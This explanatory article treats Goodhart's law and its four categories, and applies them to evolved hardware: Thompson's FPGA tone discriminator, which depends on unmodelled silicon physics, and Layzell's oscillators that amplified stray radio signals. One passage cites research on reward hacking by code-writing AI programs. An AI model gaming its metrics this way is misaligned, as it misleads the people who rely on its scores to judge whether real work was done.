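# Evolved circuits and simulator exploits as cases of Goodhart's law

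## Goodhart's law, its four categories, and how evolutionary search scores designs

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once someone uses it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he recalls that central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by taking as an intermediate target the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. He adds that he meant the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

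Engineers meet a similar problem when they use a program to search for designs. The program proposes designs, a test gives each one a score, and the program bases its next proposals on the high scorers. Since the 1990s, researchers have recorded cases in which the winners scored well because of a physical effect or simulator error that nobody had taken into account. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a chip to tell two tones apart, and it depended partly on cells with no wired path to its output. Some evolved oscillators turned out to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Whether these are ordinary instances of Goodhart's law, and which category they belong to, depends on what the law covers.

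### Goal, metric and Goodhart effect

Much later work takes its vocabulary from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, revised 2019). The paper describes a regulator steering a system that can be in many possible states. The goal, G, gives each state s a number G(s) for how good that state really is from the regulator's point of view. The regulator does not know G(s) well enough to act on it, so it acts on a metric M(s), also called the proxy. In the simplest case, the regulator fixes a threshold c and permits only the states in which M(s) ≥ c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and metric collapse.

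For example, an engineer may want a legged robot to have a stable gait (G) but have no formula for stability, so the engineer measures how far the robot walks before it falls (M). The two correlate well enough among ordinary walking programs, but they may not among the few programs that score highest after a computer has tested many thousands.

### One evolutionary algorithm, step by step

An evolutionary algorithm does this kind of selection by breeding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, lists the ingredients as replication, variation and selection. The program copies a data structure, changes the copies at random, and uses a score to choose which copies reproduce. That score, called the fitness function, is the algorithm's M. The paper gives the robot's walking distance as an example.

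Evolutionary algorithms differ in their details, but one complete example shows the mechanism. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and wiring are set by a string of bits. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits, and the algorithm worked as follows.

1. *Population.* The program writes fifty random strings.
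2. *Fitness.* It loads each string onto the chip in turn, runs the circuit that results, and records one number for how well the output separates the two tones. Thompson calls this intrinsic evolution, because every circuit runs on real hardware and none in a simulation.
3. *Selection.* The program ranks the fifty strings by score. The best one passes unchanged into the next generation. Children fill the other 49 places, and the program draws their parents at random with odds that rise with rank, so that the top string can expect twice as many offspring as the string in the middle.
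4. *Crossover.* With probability 0.7 the program cuts two parent strings at the same random point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Otherwise the child starts as a copy of one parent.
5. *Mutation.* The program flips each bit with a small fixed probability, set so that a child carries 2.7 changes on average. Some children carry several, and roughly one in fifteen carries none. The new fifty then go back to step 2.

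The mutation rate is a compromise. If it is too low, the population gets stuck at the nearest local optimum; if it is too high, random damage undoes gains faster than selection can preserve them. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands explain this balance in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, and why they prefer to select by rank. Under ranking, the best design has the same expected number of offspring however large or small its lead, which keeps selection pressure steady through a long run. It also means that a circuit that edges ahead through some faint stray effect gets the full advantage of ranking first, and its descendants can then build on the effect.

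None of the five steps refers to how a design earns its score. The engineer's intentions enter only through the score from step 2, so anything that affects that score can shape the outcome, whether or not the engineer knows about it. As Thompson points out, nobody can solve the coupled equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit, so human designers split the system into parts, limit how the parts may affect one another, and build upward from there. This makes the circuit intelligible and also shuts out most stray influences. An evolutionary algorithm has no such restriction, because it can try variations and keep those that score well without anyone understanding the circuit.

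The algorithm also does not favor the intended solution over a loophole. Lehman and colleagues observe that the loophole is often functionally simpler, in which case the search is likely to reach it sooner. Simulations create more loopholes because they rarely match real physics exactly, and the search can amplify a small flaw into the main feature of the winning design. But an unnoticed effect can help only if it is present while the test runs and a short series of mutations leads to it, with each step scoring at least about as well as the one before.

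### Selecting among states: regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four categories, which Garrabrant had first proposed in 2017, and they warn that the four often occur together. In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for its noise. The simple model is

M = G + noise,

where the noise is a normally distributed random error. Suppose that G and the noise both have mean zero and variance 1, and are independent. Then a design that scores 6 has an expected goal value of only 3, because half of a high score is typically luck, and a fresh test of the same design would on average return 3. A basketball scout who picks by height alone runs into this. Height does help, but MIRI's *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the best player stands 6 feet 3 inches and that a random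 seven-footer would probably not be as good.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, since any inexact metric produces it. It is also fairly mild, at least when the noise is normally distributed. The top scorer tends to do worse on the goal than its score suggests, but it is still the best choice on average. According to the results gathered in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful when extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. As extreme errors become more common than extreme goal values, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers falls to zero and can then turn negative, at which point further optimization lowers the expected value of the goal.

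*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection moves into a region where the earlier relation between metric and goal no longer holds. The paper divides it into two forms.

The first is *model insufficiency*. The regulator has learned a simplified relation that is roughly right in the region observed so far, and selection then moves outside that region. The paper writes M = G(s) + G′(s), which can be read as the goal plus an error that depends on the state, unlike the random noise in the regressional model. For example, the true goal might be G = s − 0.1s³, while the regulator, having seen only values of s between 0 and 1, uses M = s. At s = 1 the metric overstates the goal by only 0.1, but at s = 4 the metric is 4 and the goal is −2.4. A gardener makes the same mistake after seeing that a handful of fertilizer helps and concluding that a sackful will help more.

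The second form is a *change in regime*. The relation may have been exactly right where the regulator learned it, but a different one applies beyond some boundary a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so the link between measured speed and storm damage changes at that point. MIRI's example for height and basketball is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk. Repeating the test exposes noise but doesn't prevent either form of extremal failure, since the gardener's sackful will kill the plants every time.

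### Changing the causes: causal Goodhart

Regressional and extremal effects need only *selection*, in which the regulator chooses among states without changing the mechanism that links G to M. In an *intervention*, the regulator acts on that mechanism. A tenant who wants a warm flat and rents the one whose wall thermometer reads highest is selecting, and may choose badly because some thermometers are inaccurate. If the tenant then points a hairdryer at the thermometer, that is an intervention, because it changes what causes the reading. The reading rises, but the flat gets no warmer. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant classify evolutionary selection as selection, because each generation's likely states come from those selected in the previous generation.

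In *causal Goodhart*, acting on the system changes or bypasses the causal link between goal and metric. This can happen even if the regulator understood the system perfectly beforehand. For example, a company with an accurate map of wind speeds can build so many windmills in one place that the wind there drops and the map no longer applies.

The paper separates three forms by where in the causal chain the regulator intervenes. A *shared cause intervention* acts on some X that influences both goal and metric. For example, two school tests may correlate because both draw on general test-taking skill. If a teacher drills that skill in everyone, the remaining correlation comes from other factors and is likely to be weaker. An *intermediary intervention* acts on a link between the goal and the metric. Illness raises body temperature, which raises the thermometer reading, so a parent who gives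 a sick child fever medicine before the school nurse's check lowers the reading without curing the illness.

In *metric manipulation*, the regulator sets M and changes nothing else. The paper's example is a teacher who alters marks. An unaltered mark carries information about learning because learning is one of its causes. Once the teacher overwrites the mark, it no longer depends on any of those causes. If the teacher gives 90 to every pupil in a class of thirty, the marks no longer distinguish between them. If the teacher alters only three marks, the other 27 remain informative, but the set as a whole is less useful. This happens whether the goal and metric were previously connected directly, by a shared cause or through an intermediate variable.

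Metric manipulation differs from the selection effects in two ways. It may leave the goal unharmed, since the pupils know exactly what they knew before. It also does not require M to be extreme. Raising a pupil's mark from 55 to 60 breaks the link between mark and knowledge as thoroughly as raising it to 100, whereas an extremal failure happens only when the search has reached an unfamiliar region.

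### Agents with other goals: adversarial Goodhart

The teacher is a causal case only while the teacher is the regulator. If a school authority judges teachers by their pupils' marks, the same alteration is *adversarial Goodhart*, in which an agent with its own goals causes the collapse. MIRI's example is basketball hopefuls who lie to scouts about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases in which the agent merely knows the regulator's metric from cases in which the regulator has given the agent a reason to care about it. They call the former *adversarial misalignment*, and connect it with Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's statement that indicators used for social decisions attract corruption. With subscripts R for regulator and A for agent, the model is

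M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X.

X is the error in the regulator's metric, M_R. The agent moves first and favours states in which its own goal and X are both high. The regulator then selects for high M_R, which also selects for high X and therefore for the agent's preferred states. Over the full set of states, the agent's metric need not correlate with its goal, and it does not when X averages zero. The correlation appears only among the states the regulator selects.

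The cases with incentives take their name from a story about colonial India, which the paper is careful to call a supposed one. British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people began to breed cobras for the bounty. In the model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent wanted already:

G_A (after) = G_A (before) + M_R.

In a *normal cobra effect*, the agent then changes the causal structure, as the breeders did by creating a new source of dead snakes. In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent only selects more strongly on the metric, which causes regressional or extremal failures.

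Goodhart himself has since studied a version of this in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), where prediction models are fitted to honest data and then applied to people who can alter their own inputs at a cost. When the cost grows with the square of the alteration, the bias in the predictions is proportional to the sum of the squared weights that the model puts on its inputs. The weights are squared because a heavier weight gives people more reason to alter the input, and the model then multiplies the alteration by that same weight.

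Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest a rough order in which the categories appear as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. An engineer who has dealt with noise therefore still has the other three to deal with. The labels remain in use, sometimes with looser meanings. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies three of them to programs that write code, and defines the extremal kind as the case where more optimization past a threshold makes things actively worse. Manheim and Garrabrant define it by the move into unfamiliar territory, which can make things actively worse but doesn't have to.

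### Causes missing from the account

All of this supposes that the regulator has some picture, right or wrong, of what produces the metric. The paper also considers pictures with something missing. An *ignored additional cause* is an overlooked factor that affects the metric or the goal but not both. For the metric, the model is

M ~ normal(X + G, σ²),

which means that M scatters around the sum of the goal and an extra influence X that the regulator has left out. In the search for a warm flat, X could be sunlight falling on some of the thermometers.

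The effect of X depends on how it behaves and on whether anyone acts on it. Under selection alone, if X has the same distribution as the error the regulator already expected, it adds noise and makes regressional Goodhart worse. In the earlier example, where G and the noise each have variance 1, an overlooked X with variance 1 lowers the expected goal value of a design that scores 6 from 3 to 2. If X has some other distribution, the result is model insufficiency, and if X contains a nonlinearity, the result is a change in regime. Manheim and Garrabrant state that selection based on such a mistaken picture does not produce causal Goodhart effects, even though the mistake is about causes.

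In the paper's model of the normal cobra effect, an agent raises the metric by finding and changing a cause Y that was unobserved or constant in the structure the regulator first considered. For example, a landlord who learns that tenants choose by thermometer reading might put a lamp beside the thermometer. The paper describes this as a form of causal Goodhart in which the agent manipulates the metric.

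An *unmodelled channel* is a physical or computational influence on the score that the designers left out of their account of the test. The term can describe evolved circuits and simulated creatures without deciding in advance which of the four categories a case belongs to. An unmodelled channel resembles an ignored additional cause, but it may help the designers' goal, harm it or leave it unaffected. In the later *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness*, Mateusz tries to recast the four categories as mistakes about a causal diagram, and he counts failing to identify a relevant variable as an error of structure. He adds that when a relation in the diagram depends on a hidden variable outside it, an intervention can appear to have broken the diagram itself.

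It is unclear whether a search that exploits an unmodelled channel falls under one of the four categories. The paper's footnote on evolution suggests a selection effect, either regressional or extremal. Yet a design that raises its score through such a channel can look much like the example of the hairdryer on the thermometer. The paper's only case of deliberately using an ignored cause requires an agent with goals, which a population of bit strings does not have.

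## Thompson's chip that told two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator is an odd first case because he hoped evolution would exploit the chip's physics. In a 1996 paper, he argued for evolving circuits on real hardware so that they could use the "genuine inherent physical behaviour of the silicon", instead of treating the chip as a fast way to run an idealised model. He had some reason for this hope. With Inman Harvey and Phil Husbands, he had already evolved a robot controller from 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops (one-bit storage elements). It used echoes from two sonars to steer the robot away from walls. Thompson and colleagues attributed the controller's small size to evolving it as physical hardware and leaving much of its timing to evolution.

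### The chip and the task

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, an array of 64 by 64 cells, each connected to its neighbours to the north, east, west and south. Each cell contains a function unit, which can compute any logical function of two inputs or act as a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of its inputs. A signal can also pass straight through a cell from one neighbour to another while the function unit does something else. Thompson gave the algorithm only a 10 by 10 corner of the array, fixed the positions of one input and one output, and set every cell outside the corner to a constant. Each of the 100 cells takes 18 bits, so the string has 1,800. No setting of those bits can damage the chip, so the program could load random strings without checking them first.

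The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, signals that jump back and forth between a low and a high voltage, at about 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, and switch as soon as the tone changed. This is easy with a clock, which lets a circuit count the ticks between one peak and the next, or with a resistor and a capacitor, which let it compare the signal with the time the capacitor takes to charge. Thompson supplied neither, and allowed no components outside the chip. A single cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts a tenth of a millisecond or a full millisecond, so the cells had to form a circuit that worked about five orders of magnitude more slowly than any one of them. Thompson reports that many people thought this could not work.

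A clock could in principle have evolved from the cells. The simplest kind is a ring oscillator, a loop of cells around which a signal circulates. According to Davidson's *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997), Thompson thought this unlikely because a ring slow enough to be useful would need far more than 100 cells.

### The score, and a loophole in the measuring equipment

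Once the program had reset the chip and loaded a design, a tone generator played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a random order and without gaps, and an analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. Let i(t) be the integrator's reading for burst t, S₁ the five bursts at 1 kHz and S₁₀ the five at 10 kHz. Thompson defined

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ · Σ i(t) over S₁ − k₂ · Σ i(t) over S₁₀ |,

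with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973.

A circuit scores zero if its average output is the same for both tones, and its score grows as the two averages move apart. The bars denote absolute value, so it doesn't matter which tone gets the high voltage.

The two constants prevent a circuit from scoring by simply passing its input through to its output. Such a circuit should score zero, since a square wave is high half the time at any frequency, but the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. When Thompson set both constants to 1, this small difference gave straight-through circuits a score, and the search got stuck on them. He therefore measured the difference and chose constants that cancelled it. The constants differ by about 0.7 percent, which implies that the integrator's reading for a straight-through circuit was higher by that much at 1 kHz than at 10 kHz.

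So an early version of the experiment had an unmodelled channel in its measuring equipment. Thompson found it because the circuits that scored well by exploiting it were obviously useless. He had no such warning about stray effects inside the silicon, because those made the circuits better at the task.

An earlier scoring rule had failed for a different reason. It measured only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0, so a circuit got no credit for shifting its output slightly in the right direction. Averaging the voltage rewards very small improvements, and Thompson considered this essential. It also means a faint physical effect can raise a circuit's score long before the effect is strong enough to switch the output.

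Each test took about five seconds, so a generation of fifty tests took just over four minutes. The whole run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

### Five thousand generations

Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output pin and photographed the best circuit's behaviour at intervals.

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
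|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 220 | copy of the input, with a very fast ripple on the high half | the same |
| 650 | high, with occasional pulses low | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost perfectly steady 5 V | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
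| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |
| 5,000 | no visible change | no visible change |

No circuit in the first population could do any part of the task. The best of the fifty random circuits held its output at 5 volts regardless of the input, and scored slightly above zero because of noise. The ripple at generation 220 is the first visible sign of unusual physical behavior, since it was faster than the chip can make proper logic transitions. By generation 1,400, a messier pattern that differed on average between the two tones had replaced the clean response to the 1 kHz tone. By generation 2,800, the polarity had flipped, which didn't lower the score because the formula uses an absolute value.

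Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors with very high amplification. Designers follow rules that keep those transistors fully on or fully off, because otherwise they couldn't reason about the chip as a set of ones and zeros. The score didn't reward circuits for following these rules. The final circuit gives a clean digital answer because the score rewarded a large voltage difference, but on the way there the cells were free to behave as amplifiers connected in loops.

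Thompson took the best individual of generation 5,000 as the final circuit. It looked perfect on the oscilloscope. When the tone changed, the output switched between a steady 5 volts and a steady 0 volts with no visible delay.

### Which cells mattered

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first traced every path of wires and function units that led to the output and deleted everything else, which was about half of the circuit. He cautiously assumed that every input to a function unit might matter, even when the unit's logic implied that it could not.

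He then tested the cells by clamping them. A program picked a cell at random, fixed the output of its function unit at 0 or 1, and ran a longer, stricter version of the fitness test. If the score did not drop, the cell stayed clamped and the program picked another. The test was not sensitive enough in the extreme top-left corner, where clamping any one cell did too little harm to detect but clamping all of them clearly hurt performance. For those cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. This left a circuit of 32 cells, and he could hold all the others constant together without changing its behaviour.

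Thompson suggests that the functional core may be small because of how the algorithm mutates circuits. Designs with fewer vital parts leave more working descendants, even when they score no better, a tendency he had described elsewhere. Leaving crossover aside, a circuit that depended on every bit would still work only in the one child in fifteen that has no mutations, while a circuit that depends on the bits of only 32 cells still works in about two in five.

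Some of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without making the circuit work worse were missing from the pruned diagram, and no path of wires led from them to the output. His drawing shades these cells grey. Some mattered much more than others. When he clamped a grey cell in the top-left corner, the output showed a few unwanted pulses or switched slightly late. When he clamped the function unit of the grey cell at the bottom right, the circuit's performance collapsed, although that unit's output led nowhere. Two signals that the circuit did use ran across that cell.

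Thompson concluded that the grey cells must act on their immediate neighbours by some route other than the ordinary wires. He suggested two candidates, the power-supply wiring that neighbouring cells share and electromagnetic coupling, but did not claim to have shown either.

### How the circuit measured time

In 1997 Thompson could still only guess how the circuit told a long cycle from a short one. He told Davidson that the feedback loops probably produced delayed copies of the signal that interfered with the original, but added, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." The chip gave only digital access to its internal points, and his colleague Paul Layzell was building a board on which they could measure the components with analogue instruments.

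Thompson and Layzell's further analysis in 1999 did not support the guess. They redrew the working cells as a logic diagram, treating every cell as digital, and divided it into three parts. Parts A and B contain feedback loops, and part C is a single loop that supplies the output. Whenever the input is high, the logic breaks every loop in A and B. For example, a loop through an AND gate is broken when the gate's other input is 0, because its output then stays at 0. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, every gate in A and B has settled to a fixed value. They measured the output and found that part C stays constant as well.

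This was hard to reconcile with the circuit's behavior. The output changes only when the input falls, and it reaches the correct value within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit also classifies a single isolated pulse correctly, although the fitness test did not require this. So when the input falls, something in the chip must already depend on how long the input was high, which is half a millisecond for the low tone and a twentieth of a millisecond for the high one. Yet no gate has changed state since the first few nanoseconds of that time.

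Thompson and Layzell doubted this result and tested it in several ways. They monitored the power the chip drew, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals out to a pin, one at a time, and found no activity. In case very short glitches were circulating unseen, they built a small detector from two spare cells, but it found none. They also simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances and built a copy from separate chips, but neither version could tell the tones apart.

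They learned more from the evolutionary record, going back through the run to the earliest circuit that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate parent always oscillated at the slower rate. Parent and child had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations had only changed details such as where a cell took an input it did not use.

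This gave them most of an explanation. Part A of the final circuit can oscillate in two ways, and the length of the preceding pulse determines which one it falls into when the input drops. Within the first 100 nanoseconds or so, B and C convert the difference into a steady high or low output. This conversion depends on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C, and Thompson and Layzell understood it well enough to reproduce it in simulation. The grey cells all lie on or next to these connections, and when the researchers varied the delays in the simulation, they got much the same faults as when they interfered with the cells. The grey cells therefore seem to fine-tune the delays.

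They could not explain how the chip retains the length of the pulse. They ruled out circuit activity, metastability (a gate hovering between two states) and the chip's own heating, and guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges while the input is high. The more important of the two physical effects, the one that measures time, therefore remained unidentified.

The fitness test lasted five seconds, so it would have missed a circuit that worked for a day and then began to malfunction. The researchers thought such long-term faults very unlikely, because their analysis showed that every high half-cycle returns the whole circuit to the same fixed state.

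### Temperature and a second patch of silicon

A circuit that keeps time by a stray property of its components is likely to drift when the components change. Thompson measured the circuit's average output over a range of input frequencies at three temperatures. At 31.2 °C, the middle of the temperature range in which the circuit had evolved, the output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output was low for more of the time as the frequency fell. The two test tones lay well outside this band, which left a good margin for drift.

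He then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Heat and cold moved the band along the frequency scale. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped briefly to 0 volts from time to time, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped briefly to 5 volts. The circuit still gave the right answer most of the time, but it worked perfectly only over about 10 degrees, the range its ancestors had been exposed to in the laboratory. Davidson gives the usual working range of a microprocessor as −20 to 80 °C.

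Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had scored best in the original region lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but another came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations of evolution in the new region, the population had a perfect circuit again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit got worse, but another worked perfectly.

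The design had thus adapted to one small patch of silicon, though not very deeply. The population had kept enough variety to cover both patches, and repair took only 100 generations, compared with the 4,100 needed to remove the last spikes the first time.

### How the story changed in retelling

Most people learned of the experiment through popular accounts, and the details became more definite in the retelling. Davidson's article says that 32 cells were essential, that "a further five" had no route to the output, and that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) adds the two numbers and reports that the chip used thirty-seven of its hundred gates. It also claims that the chip could no longer tell the tones apart when the researcher disabled any one of the five.

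The 1996 paper gives a single figure of 32 cells for the whole circuit, most naturally read as including the grey cells, which it doesn't count separately. The circuit didn't always stop working when Thompson clamped a grey cell. One of them was vital, but clamping those in the corner caused occasional pulses or a short delay. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) stays closer to the paper, with the milder claim that some apparently unnecessary parts were essential to correct performance.

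Damn Interesting also gives magnetic flux as the most likely link between the unconnected cells and the rest. Thompson raised this as one of two possibilities in 1996, and the account leaves out the later finding about delays. It also reports that the circuit identified the tones with a success rate of more than 50 percent by generation 1,400, but Thompson's test measured only average voltages and never counted right and wrong answers.

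When Thompson wrote the original paper in 1996, he had not tried the circuit on a second chip, so the claim that it worked on only one chip was untested. He raised the problem as a question and investigated it by moving the circuit within the same chip. In the 1999 analysis, the circuit was transferred to another chip of the same type and performed worse. Damn Interesting's wording, that the program "did not work reliably" on other chips, is therefore fair.

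Retellings like these make the experiment sound like magic and focus on the five mysterious cells, but the circuit's most serious dependence on unmodelled physics was in its timing. That dependence would have remained even if every cell had been wired to the output.

Davidson says that the circuit used fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have needed. Thompson is more guarded in the paper. He thinks it reasonable to say that the circuit takes up significantly less silicon, and adds that "genius designers" could always prove him wrong.

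### Scoring on several chips at once

Thompson proposed a remedy in the same paper. He would take about ten chips of the same type from different manufacturing batches, so that they differed as much as possible. He would hold the chips at different temperatures with electric heat pumps and vary their supply voltages over the permitted range. Each design would run on all the chips, and he would score it on how well it did under every condition. The tests would take no longer, since the chips can run in parallel.

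The plan changes what the score can reward without restricting the search. A quirk of one chip would help a design on only that chip, while an effect common to all ten would help it on every chip. Thompson admitted that success was not certain, because no test could cover every combination of chip, temperature and voltage. He hoped that a design with general properties would be easier to evolve than one that relied on ten sets of quirks.

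By the time Davidson wrote, the number of chips was down to five. Thompson planned to score circuits on temperature as well, and, if that failed, to give the chip a clock without telling the algorithm what to do with it. Pierre Marchal, a researcher in computer architecture, told Davidson that anyone who found a fault in an evolved circuit could add a constraint to the fitness test and evolve a better circuit. This works only for faults that somebody has found, and Thompson found the temperature problem because he tested for it with a light bulb.

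Thompson built the equipment and called it the Evolvatron. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes it as an artificial environment that exposed candidate circuits to a set of controlled conditions while they evolved. Thompson and Layzell presented *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000) at a conference on evolvable systems in Edinburgh. Later work at Sussex applied the same idea to a field-programmable transistor array, a chip in which a program can connect individual transistors, and evolved circuits that worked correctly in several areas of the array.

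### Repeating the experiment on current chips

For about two decades hardly anyone could repeat Thompson's work because manufacturers stopped selling suitable chips. Xilinx had published which bit controlled which switch in its XC6200 series, but then discontinued the series. Manufacturers stopped documenting their configuration formats and began to encrypt them, which Whitley and colleagues attribute to cost and security. Others in the field had blamed the decline of such work on slow tests and the difficulty of scaling up, but Whitley and colleagues think the loss of the chip explains more. The work became possible again after 2015, when engineers presented a reverse-engineered map of the bits in the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA.

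Whitley's team used a column of 96 logic blocks on the iCE40, close to Thompson's 100. The modern blocks are much more complicated, at 864 bits each, so the team disabled most of the options, leaving each block with a choice of inputs from its eight neighbours and one logical function. As in the original, they supplied no clock. Loading a design took about 3.5 seconds. To check that the method worked, they first evolved circuits whose output voltage swung as widely as possible. They then evolved an oscillator with a set frequency, one of the tasks Thompson had tackled before the tone discriminator.

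The oscillator's score was one divided by the difference between the target frequency and the number of pulses a microcontroller counted in one second. After about 75 generations, the best circuit reached the maximum score. An oscilloscope showed that its output was a high voltage with dips at irregular intervals, and the measured frequency varied between samples, missing the target by as much as 100 Hz. The researchers suggest that a one-second count may be too short to enforce a regular rhythm. This is a small example of a circuit scoring well without being the oscillator its designers had in mind.

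The evolved oscillator also depended on its particular chip. When Whitley and colleagues loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, it produced no output on two of them and oscillated on the third at around 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero. The evolved behaviour returned after the chip had cooled. At 7 °C the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until it approached its normal temperature.

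A comparison they ran beforehand helps show how much of this is special to evolved circuits. They designed a simple ring oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips, where it ran at between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz. Even this simple circuit's frequency varied by about 6 percent between chips, but it ran on all four, while the evolved circuit failed outright on two out of three.

In 2021 the team was still working on the tone discriminator, which takes much longer to evolve. A year later, a different group, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), reported in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* that they had mapped Thompson's set-up onto the iCE40 and evolved a circuit that discriminated between tones. Their method reconfigures the chip more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches, which helps because the search has to load every candidate. Anyone can now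 try this at modest cost, using the public software project *BitstreamEvolution*, which gives instructions for connecting an iCE40 to an Arduino, a hobbyist's microcontroller board.

*Evolution in Materio* describes a device that did the same task without an FPGA. Researchers evolved it to separate 100 Hz from 5 kHz using the physics of a material, though some of their runs failed. They scored it by the percentage of samples in which the output was on the correct side of 0.1 volts, the sort of pass-or-fail threshold with which Thompson's early attempts had failed.

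### The metric, the channel and two possible goals

In Thompson's experiment, M is the calibrated difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, measured over five seconds on one region of one chip at the temperature of his laboratory. The channel has two parts. One is the effect, perhaps a stray capacitance, that lets the chip retain the length of a pulse while its gates are not switching. The other is the influence of neighbouring cells on signal delays, including cells with no wired connection to the output. Both are properties of the silicon in that region at that temperature, and Thompson had deliberately left them out of any account of how the circuit should work.

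The designer's goal, G, is harder to specify. If G is a circuit that separates the two tones under the test conditions, the experiment fully achieved it. High scores went with good discrimination up to the top of the range, and the winning circuit could also classify single pulses and frequencies that were not used in testing. On this reading, the circuit used the channel to do its job, and M and G never diverged.

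If G is a portable circuit, one that an engineer could load onto any chip of the same type and use in a warm room, the result falls short. Moving the circuit a short distance across the chip lowered its score by 7 percent, moving it to another chip made it worse, and a temperature change of about ten degrees caused errors. These weaknesses could not lower M during the run because every test used the same cells at nearly the same temperature. Thompson also wanted a portable circuit. He calls the tendency of evolved circuits to fit their test conditions too closely the outstanding problem with his approach, and he designed the ten-chip test so that the score would better reflect whether engineers could use the circuit.

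## Evolved oscillators that amplified radio signals from nearby computers

While Thompson studied the tone discriminator, Paul Layzell was building a board that let researchers probe almost any point in an evolved circuit. Layzell used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that turn a steady supply voltage into a regularly repeating signal, and half of his runs produced one. Some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate and seemed to be amplifying radio waves from the computers in the laboratory.

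### A circuit board made of switches

Layzell (1998) explains in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that he did not want to rely on FPGAs for this research because the manufacturer chooses the basic component and how the components may connect, and because test equipment cannot reach most of the chip's interior. His board is a triangular grid of 48 by 48 wires with about 1,500 electronic switches, each of which joins two wires when closed. Researchers plug in up to six small boards carrying the components they want to study, and the switches can connect them in any combination. Layzell puts the number of possible circuits at 10^420. A computer can set all the switches in less than a millisecond.

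Each closed switch behaves like a resistor of roughly 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance. Layzell expected that evolved circuits might use these properties. He planned to rebuild such circuits on a conventional board with ordinary resistors in place of the switches, since a circuit that relied on some subtler property of the switches would then behave differently.

### The task and the score

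Conventional oscillators keep time with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies require a larger capacitor or resistor. Large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so manufacturers usually put them outside it, which adds cost. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator with a precise frequency and no capacitors, so he gave the algorithm ten bipolar transistors and a target of 25 kHz. Evolution had already produced a tone discriminator that got its timing from stray properties of the hardware.

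Bird and Layzell described the experiment in a 2002 paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. Their algorithm resembled Thompson's, but each circuit was tested on only 2 milliseconds of output, whereas his tests lasted five seconds. After loading a circuit, the computer waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle and then took 20 samples, 100 microseconds apart.

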